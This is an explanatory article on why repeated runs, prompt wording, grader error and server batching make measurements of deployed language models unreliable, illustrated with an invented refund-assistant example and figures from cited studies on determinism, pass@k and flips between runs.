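# How Repetition, Wording and Missing Ground Truth Distort Measurements of Deployed Language Models

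## What a team can see of a language model in use

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a large amount of text so that it can predict what is likely to come next in any text it receives. Companies build products on these models, such as support desks, document search and coding tools. Such a product is in production once it serves real users rather than testers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any system that processes live data and whose outputs affect users, other software or an organisation's decisions.

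The team behind such a product wants to know whether its answers are good. Ordinary software monitoring covers speed, availability and error rates, so it can miss bad answers. Naveed and colleagues point out that a system can stay online and return technically valid responses while their quality falls. Evidence that more specialised monitoring works is also limited. Of the 78 sources in their review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine report an evaluation in live production.

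### From request to answer

In this invented example, an online shop lets a language model decide refund requests. The shop's policy allows returns requested within 30 days of delivery. On 3 April a customer writes, "I'd like to return my headphones."

Before sending that sentence to the model, the shop's software puts a system prompt in front of it. The team wrote this prompt for use with every customer message, and customers never see it. It contains the refund policy, the current date and an instruction to begin every reply with one of three words: Approve, Deny or Escalate (which passes the case to a human). The software also adds the order record, which shows that the order was placed on 1 March and was delivered on 5 March. Twenty-nine days have passed since delivery, so the right answer is Approve.

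The combined text then goes to a provider, a company that hosts the model on its own machines. Software there cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. From the whole sequence the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula, which Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, set out, turns these scores into probabilities:

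$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{y_j/T}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $N$ is the number of possible tokens, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting the shop can choose. The software then draws one token at random using these probabilities. Suppose the logits for the first word of the reply are 2.0 for Approve, 1.6 for Deny and 0 for Escalate, and the logits of all other tokens are too low to matter.

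| Temperature | Approve | Deny | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.4% | 37.1% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 68.1% | 30.6% | 1.2% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token. At temperature 1, more than a third of customers with this exact request would get a denial, even though the policy, order and model are the same every time.

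After each draw, the software appends the new token to the text and the model computes new logits, until the reply is complete. Early draws therefore affect all later ones. Once the text contains "Deny", the likely continuations are reasons for a denial. Some models produce long reasoning before the reply, so the decision comes after hundreds of draws.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the deliberate randomness but doesn't change how close the model's probabilities for competing answers were. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, notes that taking the top token yields a single answer even where the probabilities are widely spread, which hides the variation that sampling would have exposed. The shop would see Approve without knowing that Deny was almost as likely. Temperature 0 also doesn't guarantee identical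 answers in practice. One reason is that many hosted services lack batch invariance, so the numbers computed for a request can depend on the other requests processed with it.

### What the log keeps

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains common field names so that different monitoring tools can read the same records. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover a single call to a model. The fields include the model the shop asked for, the model that answered, the temperature, the number of tokens in and out, the reason the reply stopped and an identifier for the response. Another field records the seed, a number that fixes the random draws, though the conventions say only that requests with the same seed are "more likely" to return the same result.

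By default, OpenTelemetry does not record the system prompt, the customer's message or the reply, because they are sensitive and often large. Teams can choose to record them. For production systems where privacy or volume is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the log. A shop that never changed the default could see that a request on 3 April used 640 input tokens and 55 output tokens and ended normally, but not whether the customer got the money.

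A later list of fields, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, includes an evaluation score, a label such as pass or fail, and the grader's explanation. These fields are useful, but they hold whatever the grader enters, right or wrong. The list has no field for logits or token probabilities, so a team that relies on it alone has no record of how small Approve's lead in probability was.

### A test set has an answer key and live traffic does not

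Before launch, the shop could collect 200 old refund requests, have an experienced clerk decide the right outcome for each, and run the assistant on all of them. The requests and the clerk's decisions form a test set, a fixed set of prompts with known answers. The team can compute the assistant's accuracy, run the set again next month and compare the results.

Many teams that deploy language models never build an answer key, meaning a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployed systems in depth and also ran a wider survey. Of the 20, 75% had no answer key. The other five teams had built their own, one from scratch with answers from experts and four from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Among the 31 respondents to the survey's question about evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check outputs. These samples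 are too small to give industry-wide rates, but the lack of an answer key is evidently not due to inexperience.

Live traffic differs from a test set because each request arrives once, in the customer's own words, and concerns a different order. The team has no second answer to compare with the first, and no clerk has decided the case in advance. Ground truth, meaning the correct answer or a verified outcome, arrives later, if at all.

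A good test score does not guarantee good performance on real traffic, either. Rao, Keller and colleagues note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026) that controlled tests cannot reproduce the range of real use. There is also a statistical reason. In *New Report*, a summary of its February 2026 publication on the statistics of AI evaluation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates two quantities that a single percentage often obscures. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the exact questions in the test set, and *generalized accuracy* is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The shop cares about generalized accuracy, but its 200 old requests are only a sample, so the uncertainty in its estimate has to account for sampling.

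Two assistants with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. NIST compared two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On the task that used simple tables of data, results varied less when a model was asked the same question again, but more from question to question, than on the task that asked whether logical arguments were valid. In the extreme case, one refund assistant might get 83% of requests right every time and the rest wrong every time, while another might have an 83% chance of getting any request right each time it is asked. A single pass through the test set can't distinguish them. The team using the first assistant should look for the kind of request that fails, whereas the second assistant's problem is inconsistency when the same request is repeated.

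### One score, five ingredients

Suppose someone, a clerk or another model, grades each of the assistant's replies from 0 to 100. A simple sum describes what ends up in the record:

**recorded score = quality on that case + effect of wording + effect of this run + effect of the model version served + error of whoever graded it**

In this sum, quality is the average score the assistant would get on this case over many runs and many equivalent wordings, with one reference version of the model and a grader who makes no mistakes. The other four terms are deviations from that average, which can be positive or negative.

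Suppose the log shows a score of 62 for the headphones request. That could be 80 − 4 − 9 + 0 − 5, from a good assistant with an awkward prompt, an unlucky run and a harsh grader, or 55 + 1 + 2 − 3 + 7, from a mediocre assistant with a lenient grader. (These numbers are invented, and nobody reading a real log would know the five terms.) One equation with five unknowns has no unique solution, and reading the log more carefully will not produce one. The team has to change one thing at a time and hold the rest fixed.

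| Term | Step that isolates it |
|---|---|
| This run | Send the identical request many times with the same settings, close together |
| Wording | Send several versions with the same meaning, repeat each, and look for differences larger than repetition alone produces |
| Model version | Keep a fixed set of requests, resend it at intervals, and compare with the earlier answers |
| Grader error | Grade the same stored replies again, then check the grades against cases with verified answers |
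| Quality on the case | Average over runs and wordings, correct for the grader, and compare with verified outcomes |

Researchers use fuller versions of the same sum. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) treats a score as an overall mean plus effects of the system, the test item, the judge, their combinations and the individual run. It explains that repetition comes first because, with one run per combination, the noise from repetition cannot be separated from the interaction between a particular system, item and judge. A single-run design therefore "cannot compute its own noise floor". The paper's experiments used three runs. Messing adds terms for wording and temperature, and researchers can use such a sum to derive how much each source contributes to the total variance. The shop also needs a term for the version served, because its provider can change the model between requests.

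The plain sum simplifies by ignoring how factors combine. A new phrasing might improve answers about damaged goods but worsen answers about late returns, and then no single number would describe the effect of wording. The sum also suits scores better than yes-or-no verdicts. A single verdict can only be 0 or 1, so for verdicts the sum describes the chance of a pass.

How much each source of variation matters can depend on whether a team measures single items or an average. In Messing's analysis of 141 safety items, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Noise from repetition was large for individual items but almost disappeared from the average. Repetition can therefore affect a customer waiting for one decision much more than a team tracking the same assistant's monthly average.

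The terms are also easy to mistake for one another. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested two older open models on paraphrased prompts and found that the spread in accuracy between paraphrases shrank considerably when a model judge graded the answers. Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording was grading error, so a team that rewrote its prompts in response would have left the faulty grading in place.

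### Did the text change, did the verdict change, was the answer right?

People who complain that a model is "inconsistent" may mean any of three things. The text may differ between two replies. The verdict may differ, whether that is the decision the shop's software acts on or the pass or fail a grader assigns. Or the answer may be wrong, which is a separate problem from inconsistency. These problems don't always occur together, as the headphones request can show.

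| What happens | Text | Verdict | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two replies approve the refund in different words | Changes | Same | Right both times |
| One reply denies the refund, the next escalates it | Changes | Changes | Wrong both times |
| Ten replies deny it in identical words, counting 33 days from the order date | Same | Same | Wrong every time |
| Two replies approve it in identical words, and between them the carrier corrects the delivery date to 2 March | Same | Same | Right, then wrong |

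Whether a reply is correct depends on facts outside it as well as on what it says. In the last row, the assistant has done nothing different, but the corrected date puts the request 32 days after delivery, outside the policy. If the order record in the prompt still has the old date, the assistant cannot take the correction into account.

A refund decision can change only if at least one word of the reply changes, but a grade can change while the text stays fixed. For example, a model judge may pass a stored reply on Monday and fail the identical reply on Tuesday.

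A language model's text often changes between runs when its answer does not. Atil and colleagues sent each question ten times at temperature 0 and recorded separately whether the full texts matched and whether the extracted answers did. On questions about whether a path returns to its starting point, GPT-4o gave ten identical texts for 46% of the questions and ten matching answers for 99.6%. On college mathematics it never gave ten identical texts, and all ten answers agreed for only half the questions. A difference in text therefore does not show whether the answer changed. These results are for 2024 models. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) found that texts differed about 1% to 7% of the time, depending on the workload, but more than 99% of outputs counted as unchanged when a model judge treated equivalent answers as the same. That last figure depends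 on the judge being right about which answers are equivalent.

A language model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Mistaking stability for correctness is the more dangerous error, because a steady assistant feels trustworthy. *When Stability Fails* (2026) had three language models select genes from experimental results according to a statistical threshold. Repeated queries gave nearly identical selections, but some of these had little or no overlap with the output of DESeq2, an established statistics package for such data.

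Consistent behaviour is some evidence that a model is right. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) studied models that carry out tasks in several steps. When a model took at most two different sequences of actions across repeated runs of a task, it finished correctly 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% when it took four or more. Much of this gap reflects task difficulty, since models tend to be both consistent and correct on easy tasks. On the hard tasks, models behaved consistently in 61 task-model pairings, and automatic scoring marked 52 of these wrong. Some of the 52 were scoring artefacts, but the paper estimates that about 70% were real errors. For the refund shop, ten matching denials of a difficult request would therefore be weak evidence that the denial was correct.

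## Why the same prompt gets different answers

The most obvious reason answers vary is that the software deliberately picks each token by a random draw whenever the temperature is above 0. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-42* that this randomness makes outputs more diverse, which suits creative work. It has no benefit when a model is deciding whether to grant a refund.

### Random draws above temperature 0

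The table below uses the headphones request from the invented refund shop, with the same logits as before: 2.0 for Approve, 1.6 for Deny and 0 for Escalate. The three temperatures above 0 are the ones the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* gives as examples of high, medium and low. The last column gives the chance that two identical requests get replies with different first words, which is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities.

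| Temperature | Approve | Deny | Escalate | Two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 50.2% | 37.7% | 12.0% | 59% |
| 0.7 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 3.5% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 88.1% | 11.9% | under 0.01% | 21% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even at a temperature of 0.2, which many people would call safe, one pair of runs in five would give different answers about the refund. The chance of drawing at least one lower-ranked token also grows with the length of the reply. If the top token had a 98% chance (an invented figure) at each of 55 steps, only about a third of replies would consist entirely of top tokens.

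Fixing the seed, the number that determines the random draws, gives the same reply every time only if the token probabilities also stay the same. Suppose that at temperature 1 the software picks Approve whenever the drawn number is below 0.554, and the seed produces 0.5535. If a tiny numerical change lowers Approve's probability to 0.553, the same draw picks Deny. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats numerical variation as a shift in token probabilities, which may matter at any temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes fixing the seed, which controls the draws, from changing the serving software, which is needed to address numerical variation.

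At temperature 0 there are no draws, so numerical variation is all that remains. It's enough to change the text.

### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so adding them can introduce rounding errors. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example with three decimal digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but keeping only three digits rounds it to 1,250.

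A computer can round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If it keeps three significant digits, adding 1,230 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,230, because 1,234 rounds down both times. Adding the two fours first gives 1,238, which rounds up to 1,240. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all close to zero.

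Tiny numerical differences can change which token a model picks when two tokens have almost equal logits. Many language models run in bfloat16, a format with eight significant binary digits. Between 8 and 16, the values it can store are 0.0625 apart (8, 8.0625, 8.125 and so on). The next example is a harder refund request than the headphones one, and each logit in it is the sum of three invented numbers.

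| Which pair the computer adds first | Approve: 8 + 0.03 + 0.03 | Deny: 0.03 + 0.025 + 8 | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first two numbers | 8 | 8.0625 | Deny |
| The last two numbers | 8.0625 | 8 | Approve |
| No rounding at all | 8.06 | 8.055 | Approve |

In the first row, 8 + 0.03 rounds back to 8, and so does the next addition, so Approve loses both small contributions. Deny's small numbers are added first and sum to 0.055, which is enough to raise its total to 8.0625. In the second row, the result is reversed. The two logits can also round to the same value. In that case, SGLang, a widely used inference engine (the software that runs a model on a server), picks the tied token that comes first in its list, as Gond and colleagues describe.

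A real logit sums thousands of products, and the hardware often adds them in a more precise format before rounding the result, so a single sum is rarely this far off. But a model has many layers, and small errors in one layer feed into the next. Even so, the swap can only happen when the top two options are nearly tied. At temperature 1, a lead of 0.0625 corresponds to probabilities of 51.6% and 48.4%. Approve's lead of 0.4 in the headphones request is more than six times as large, so rounding errors of this size would leave it on top.

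Once one word differs between two runs, the model computes everything after it from a different text. Gond and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then ran them again at six requests per second, and compared the outputs over 512 tokens. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and some outputs matched all the way through. After the first mismatch, most outputs mismatched again almost immediately. This comparison is strict, because one extra word shifts every later token out of alignment even if the meaning stays the same. It also doesn't measure how often a verdict changes along with the text.

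### Why the order changes from one request to the next

A provider's server saves time by processing many customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch keeps changing as new requests join and finished ones leave. The calculations run on GPUs, chips with many cores that work in parallel, and a small program called a kernel carries out each operation.

With a large batch, a kernel can give each core its own rows of numbers to add from start to finish. With a small batch, that would leave cores idle, so the kernel splits one row's sum among several cores, then adds the partial sums. Grouping the same numbers differently changes the rounding. Three operations in a typical model involve such sums: matrix multiplication, normalisation (which rescales a list of numbers) and attention (which combines information from the earlier tokens).

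Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the effect by multiplying one row by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the other rows don't affect the first row's result, but the two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The lab had filled the matrices with large positive and negative numbers that mostly cancel, which makes rounding errors unusually visible, so 1,669 is not a typical error.

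Batch size depends on how busy the server is. The shop's request might share a batch with two others at three in the morning and with sixty at noon, and the model's logits could differ slightly between the two batches. A service whose logits vary in this way lacks batch invariance. The other requests affect only how the kernel groups its additions, so no information passes from one customer to another.

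In some models, the answer depends more directly on the other requests. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. *DiFR* (2025) explains that experts have limited capacity, so the choice of expert for one token can depend on which other texts the server is processing. This could change the result by more than a rounding error.

How a server splits up a single request also affects the answer. It may process a long prompt in several pieces, or reuse stored results for an opening it has seen before. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports 50 trials on Qwen3-8B, another small open model. With one of the attention kernels tested, a single prompt in batches of varying size produced four distinct outputs. When the developers mixed prompts that shared the start of one long text,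 the prompt with a shared start of 2,048 tokens produced 18 distinct outputs.

### Do parallel threads finish in random order?

A common explanation for this variation is that a GPU runs thousands of threads in parallel. If each thread added its result to a running total as soon as it finished, the order of addition would depend on which threads finished first, and the rounding would vary at random.

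Thinking Machines Lab objects that the same multiplication on the same GPU doesn't vary. It multiplied the same two 2,048-by-2,048 matrices in bfloat16 1,000 times, and every result matched the first exactly, even though the test involved both parallel threads and floating-point rounding.

According to the lab, a language model typically computes the next token without atomic adds, the first-come, first-served additions in the popular explanation, because the kernels combine partial sums in a fixed order. A server that received the same requests in the same batches would return identical outputs. But a customer can't see or control the other requests, so the results look random to that customer.

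Gond and colleagues also found no atomic reductions in the kernels that compute a model's output, and *The Token Not Taken* calls the popular explanation incomplete. That seems fair, because rounding causes the differences, but the batch determines the order of addition in ordinary serving.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a paper that argues against making inference deterministic, notes, however, that some libraries do use atomic operations for speed. vLLM, another popular inference engine, is an example. According to its *Batch Invariance* documentation, turning on the batch-invariant mode replaces atomic additions in part of the code for LoRA, a way of customising a model with a small set of extra weights. A team that runs its own LoRA model in the default mode could therefore have both problems.

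Hardware is another cause. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which the number of GPUs, their type and the numerical precision all affected the outputs and accuracy of reasoning models at temperature 0. A provider that spreads its traffic over several kinds of GPU could therefore return different answers to the same prompt even under a constant load.

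### A thousand replies about Richard Feynman

The clearest evidence for the batch explanation comes from an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab changed the kernels but kept the prompt and model fixed. The lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 with the model's reasoning mode off. Each reply was 1,000 tokens long.

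The 1,000 replies contained 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. They first differed at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight replies can account for at most eight of the 80 texts, so most of the texts must have come from later differences among the other 992. When the lab repeated the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

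Switching the kernels removed all the variation, which is strong evidence that the original kernels caused it. The experiment is weaker evidence of how much variation a team should expect, because it used one model and one prompt, which asked for a long essay. A 55-token refund reply would have ended before the first split, although another prompt could produce a near-tie between candidates for the reply's first word. The first split was also harmless, since Queens is part of New York City and both versions are true.

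How often batching changes a token varies widely between workloads, so a team can't assume that a rate measured on someone else's workload applies to its own. LLM-42, a system built by Gond and colleagues, generates tokens in the normal fast way and then recomputes them in fixed-size groups, so that the order of addition is always the same. If a token doesn't match, the system discards it and everything after it, and continues from the recomputed token. The number of discards shows how often ordinary batching changes a token. The system discarded tokens 96 times across 4,096 requests from a set of chatbot conversations, and 3,351 times across 4,096 requests based on scientific papers, although the average output length was nearly the same in both sets. The scientific prompts were much longer, but in the paper's artificial workloads the count did not rise steadily with prompt length.

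### What repeatability costs

Batch-invariant kernels always add up the numbers in a given row in the same order, even when another order would be faster. Thinking Machines Lab measured the slowdown by generating 1,000 outputs of about 100 tokens each with Qwen3-8B on one GPU. The standard version of vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard version.

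Both major open engines, vLLM and SGLang, now offer a deterministic mode. In vLLM the mode is still in beta. It supports certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, and the tested models include DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. According to the documentation, which gives no figure, the mode may be slower. In SGLang the mode is off unless users turn it on at launch.

| System | Where the cost was measured | Cost of determinism |
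|---|---|---|
| vLLM, Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 prototype | 1,000 short outputs | 42 seconds against 26 |
| SGLang, LMSYS's own test | 256 requests of three lengths | 34% more time on average with its two faster attention kernels |
| SGLang, test by Gond and colleagues | 4,096 requests in each of eight workloads | 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second |
| LLM-42 | 11 simultaneous requests, one of them deterministic | Under 3% fewer tokens per second |

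The last row depends on being able to choose exact repeatability for each request, which SGLang's mode doesn't allow. In the same 11-request test, SGLang had to run the whole batch on the slower kernels because of one request, and its output fell by 56%. Gond and colleagues designed LLM-42 as a rival to that approach, and the test shows LLM-42 at its best. Their general point still holds, because a shop might want exact repeatability for audits and tests without slowing the service for every customer. LMSYS itself recommends SGLang's mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

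Even a deterministic engine gives identical results only under fixed conditions, which *DiFR* lists as the same model, inference software and device. A new GPU or a software update can change the rounding.

A team measuring variation in SGLang's deterministic mode also has to send a different seed with each request. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains that this mode works above temperature 0 by fixing the random draws, and that the seed is 42 unless a request sets another. A team could set the temperature to 1, send a request 50 times, get 50 identical replies and wrongly conclude that the assistant is steady, when the replies matched because every request used the same random draws.

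### What customers of hosted models can set in 2026

The refund shop doesn't run its own engine, so it can only use the settings its provider offers, and some leading models no longer let users change the temperature. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 5, like Opus 4.7, rejects any request with a non-default temperature. The same applies to top_p and top_k, which limit the draw to the more likely tokens. Anthropic's reference text for its programming library still describes a temperature between 0 and 1, with a default of 1. It warns that even at 0 the results "will not be fully deterministic", which applies to models that still accept the setting.

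OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* covers the amount of reasoning and answer length but mentions neither temperature nor seed. For the earlier GPT-5 models, a user's post in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT-5 models* quotes an error message saying that only the default temperature of 1 is allowed. But a table that users compiled in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists GPT-5.2 as accepting a temperature setting when its reasoning is switched off. These are users' reports about particular versions, so a developer should send a test request before relying on them.

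Cohere, a smaller provider, still documents a seed parameter. In *Predictable outputs*, it promises that consecutive requests with the same seed will return the same tokens, but warns that behind-the-scenes model updates may break this.

Software between the shop and the provider can hide the problem. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, ignores the temperature for Claude Opus 4.7, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. The shop would get no error and could believe its setting of 0 was in force. Agno's *Honor temperature 0 on Claude for deterministic output* describes a bug in the Agno library that treated a temperature of 0 as unset, so the provider's default of about 1 applied. In either case, a log of the requested temperature would show 0.

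These restrictions also complicate comparisons between models. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on removing patient identifiers from clinical notes. It set the temperature to 0 for seven of them, but Claude Opus 4.8 didn't accept the setting through Amazon's cloud service. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) also had to use different settings for different models. One model may look less steady than another in such a comparison because of the settings.

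The argument about temperature 0 is therefore mostly irrelevant to a team that uses one of the restricted models. Random draws are again a common cause of variation, and the team can't turn them off. If the team needs exact repeatability, it can run an open model on its own machines in deterministic mode, which is slower.

Exact repeatability still wouldn't make the decisions right. In the near-tie above, one order of addition always gives Deny and the other always gives Approve, and engineers choose the order for speed and consistency, not to follow the refund policy. Even with perfect arithmetic, the token with the highest logit can be the wrong decision. A deterministic server also makes near-ties harder to notice. Repeated requests to an ordinary server may occasionally reveal one, as the eight unusual Feynman replies did, but a deterministic server at temperature 0 returns the same reply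 every time.

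## How often a repeated task turns from success to failure

A flip is a change of verdict between two runs of the same task, such as from pass to fail. Flips are rarer than changes of wording, but a flip changes whether the customer gets the money. An average score doesn't show how many flips occurred.

### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Suppose the assistant decides a particular request correctly with probability $p$ on each run, and the runs are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chances of another. Each run fails with probability $1-p$, and all $k$ runs fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. In every other case at least one run succeeds, which gives the measure called pass@k:

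$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The chance that all $k$ runs succeed is called pass^k:

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

With $p$ at 80%, the two measures move apart quickly.

| Runs | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 41% |
| 8 | 99.9997% | 16.8% |

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes pass@k as an optimistic bound on performance and pass^k as a pessimistic one. Pass@k suits work where someone can recognise the successful attempt, such as code that comes with tests. The refund shop can't use it that way, because nobody knows which of eight replies is right and the customer receives only one. Pass^k is closer to what the shop needs, which is the same correct decision for every customer with the same case.

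Both formulas require independent runs. Runs that share a seed on a deterministic server are identical, and an outage can make a group of runs fail together.

### Two assistants that both score 80%

Pass^k can tell apart two refund assistants with the same average. Suppose both score 80% on the shop's 200 old requests. Assistant A always gets the same 160 right, and Assistant B has an 80% chance on every request. (Both are invented.)

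| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | 80% | 99.9997% |
| pass^8 | 80% | 16.8% |
| Requests that flip between two runs | 0 | 64 on average |

The last row follows from the two ways a request can flip. Assistant B succeeds and then fails with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and fails and then succeeds with the same probability, so 32% of the requests flip.

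Real assistants fall between A and B, so their pass^8 could be anything from 16.8% to 80%, and the average success rate doesn't narrow that range. To find the actual value, the team has to repeat each request, calculate pass^k for each one, and then average the results.

Raising an observed success rate to a power also overstates reliability, on average, when there are few runs. Suppose a request succeeded in eight runs out of ten, and we want to estimate the chance that eight runs would all succeed. The power formula gives 0.8⁸, or 16.8%. Another method is to count the possible sets of eight runs among those ten. Only one of the 45 sets contains nothing but successes, which gives 2.2%. Averaged over many tasks, the counting method has no bias.

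### Ten identical prompts about 719 hypotheses

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 open-access articles in marketing and management journals was true or false. They repeated the identical prompt ten times for each hypothesis and compared the answers with the articles' findings. They ran the test in mid-2024 with GPT-3.5 and again in mid-2025 with GPT-5 mini. The study, *Unstable Intelligence*, was led from Washington State University and published in the Rutgers Business Review.

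Average accuracy rose from 76.5% to 80%. The table shows how many of the ten answers to each hypothesis were correct. The article groups together hypotheses with zero to three correct answers, so the figures for one to three come from subtracting the hypotheses with none.

| Correct answers out of ten | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Four to nine | 13.3% | 9.2% |
| One to three | 6.5% | 4.0% |
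| None | 13.9% | 13.9% |

According to the journal article, in 2025 ChatGPT answered 72.9% of the hypotheses correctly all ten times and another 13.9% wrongly all ten times. It therefore gave the same answer every time for 86.8% of them, up from 80.2% in 2024. WCBM's *Study finds ChatGPT answers inaccurate and inconsistent, Washington State University says* matches the article in reporting that ChatGPT consistently judged 73% of the statements accurately. Ammon News' *Study finds ChatGPT gets science wrong more often than you think* instead reports that ChatGPT gave consistent answers about 73% of the time.

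These results are much closer to Assistant A than to Assistant B. With an 80% chance of answering each hypothesis correctly, ChatGPT would have got about 11% of them right ten times in a row. It actually got 72.9% right all ten times, because its answers to most hypotheses were either consistently right or consistently wrong. About 70% of its wrong answers in 2025 came from hypotheses it always got wrong.

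Cicek and colleagues advise managers to ask important questions several times and compare the answers. This comparison would expose the 13% of hypotheses on which the 2025 answers were mixed, but not the larger group on which ChatGPT gave the same wrong answer every time. Changing the model did little to remove those mistakes either. ChatGPT tended to struggle with the same hypotheses in both years, as shown by a correlation of 0.77 between the two years' scores for individual hypotheses.

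ChatGPT made most of its errors on hypotheses that the original research had not supported. It classified only 13.6% of these correctly in 2024 and 16.4% in 2025. It had a strong tendency to answer "true".

This also makes the 80% less impressive. ChatGPT could have reached that overall accuracy only if at most about 24% of the hypotheses were unsupported, even if it judged every supported one correctly. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least about 76%. The article adjusts the 80% for chance and gets 60%, but it uses a coin toss as the baseline, which is too low when most of the right answers are "true".

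The article acknowledges that published results can be wrong, so some ChatGPT answers counted as errors may be correct. It also doesn't report the temperature, so its figures can't separate the effect of random sampling from the numerical variation that remains at temperature 0.

### How a steady average hides flips

If 10 of the shop's 200 test requests change from success to failure between two runs and another 10 change from failure to success, the score stays the same. A team that looked only at the score would conclude that nothing had changed.

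In *MemCode*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a system of the same name, which stores facts from long conversations so that a model can answer questions about them later. They ran it six times at temperature 0 on the same 1,540 questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the model. The totals look very stable, ranging from 1,199 to 1,212 correct answers (77.86% to 78.70%), a spread of 0.84 percentage points.

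The paper gives the total for each run but not which questions flipped. Between the lowest and highest runs, at least 13 questions must have flipped, and as many as 669 could have if the 341 questions answered wrongly in one run were all different from the 328 answered wrongly in the other. The scores by question type suggest that some changes cancelled out in the totals. The third run scored lowest of the six on questions that combine several facts but highest on questions about time.

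The spread of the totals allows a rough estimate. If question $i$ has success probability $p_i$ and the questions vary independently, the variance of the total number of correct answers is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

Each question flips between two runs with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, so the expected number of flips is twice the sum of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over all questions. The variance of MemCode's six totals is about 29, which suggests around 57 flips between any two runs, or 4% of the questions.

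Six runs are too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95% interval for the variance gives a range of about 22 to 344 flips. Questions about the same conversation also rely on the same stored facts, so they may not vary independently. GPT-4o-mini also graded the answers, so some flips could be changes in the grade alone. Even so, the estimate shows how a few dozen answers can change while the average stays within one point.

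In *WatchPoint*, Yang, Yang and Liu (2026) counted flips directly and found far more. They tested agents, which are models that work through a task in steps and use tools such as a terminal or a web browser. The agents had to build 50 web projects, each with 20 tasks in a fixed order. Automatic tests checked each task, and an agent that failed a task twice had to skip the rest of the project.

WatchPoint is a simulated user that inspects the web application after a failed first attempt and passes its observations to the agent, so it can't affect the first attempt. The coding model MiniMax M2.7 was run with and without it, both times at temperature 0. The first-attempt pass rate was 18.0% in one run and 16.4% in the other, but 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between pass and fail. Roughly 65 tasks passed only in the higher-scoring run, and roughly 48 passed only in the other. With another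 model, GLM-5, 104 of 820 tasks flipped.

Some of the 113 flips may be effects of the simulated user, although Yang and colleagues treat them all as run-to-run variation because the simulated user can't act until a first attempt has failed. Each task builds on the one before, so if the simulated user's advice helps the agent complete task 3 after a failed attempt, the agent attempts task 4, which it would otherwise have skipped, and starts from different code.

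Projects where the team had switched off the simulated user provide cleaner evidence. On one of them, *fastify*, the agent passed 25% of the tasks on the first attempt in one run and none in the other, although both runs had the same setup. Judging from the logs, chance differences in timing were the likely cause. For example, a web server might take longer to start in one run, so the agent would get an error message and try to fix a problem that didn't exist.

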